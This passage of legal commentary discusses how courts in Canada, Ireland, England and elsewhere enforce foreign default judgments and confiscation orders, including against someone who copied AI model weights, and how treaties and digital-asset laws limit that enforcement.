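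The person who copied the weights has not appeared, and countries differ on when to enforce foreign judgments against absent defendants. Canadian courts will do so if the dispute had a real and substantial connection with the foreign country. The Irish Supreme Court declined to adopt that test in *Re Flightlease* (2012) and kept older rules, based mainly on whether the defendant was present in the foreign country or took part in the case. In the helmet dispute, Lucasfilm won a $20 million default judgment in California before the case reached the UK Supreme Court. The English courts would not enforce it, because selling to Americans over the internet did not make the seller present in the United States. If the bank won a default judgment against the copier in Toronto, an Irish court could refuse to enforce it for the same reason.

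Treaties help only a little. An Irish judgment is enforceable almost automatically across the European Union, but the other four states are not members. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is meant to make civil judgments enforceable in more countries, but it excludes intellectual property. By 2025, Ireland was the only one of the five states to have joined, through the Union.

Confiscation is even harder, since courts don't normally enforce another state's penal orders unless a treaty or statute allows it. If the court in Tianjin orders the confiscation of Qian's bitcoin, China will still need Britain's help to get it.

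Clifford Chance's *Code is law* (2023) suggests that some states may instead respond to England's owner-friendly decisions by passing laws that block foreign judgments about digital assets, in order to attract software developers. An Irish judgment would have little effect in such a state, so anyone setting up an AI to avoid creditors would have a good reason to keep its key there.
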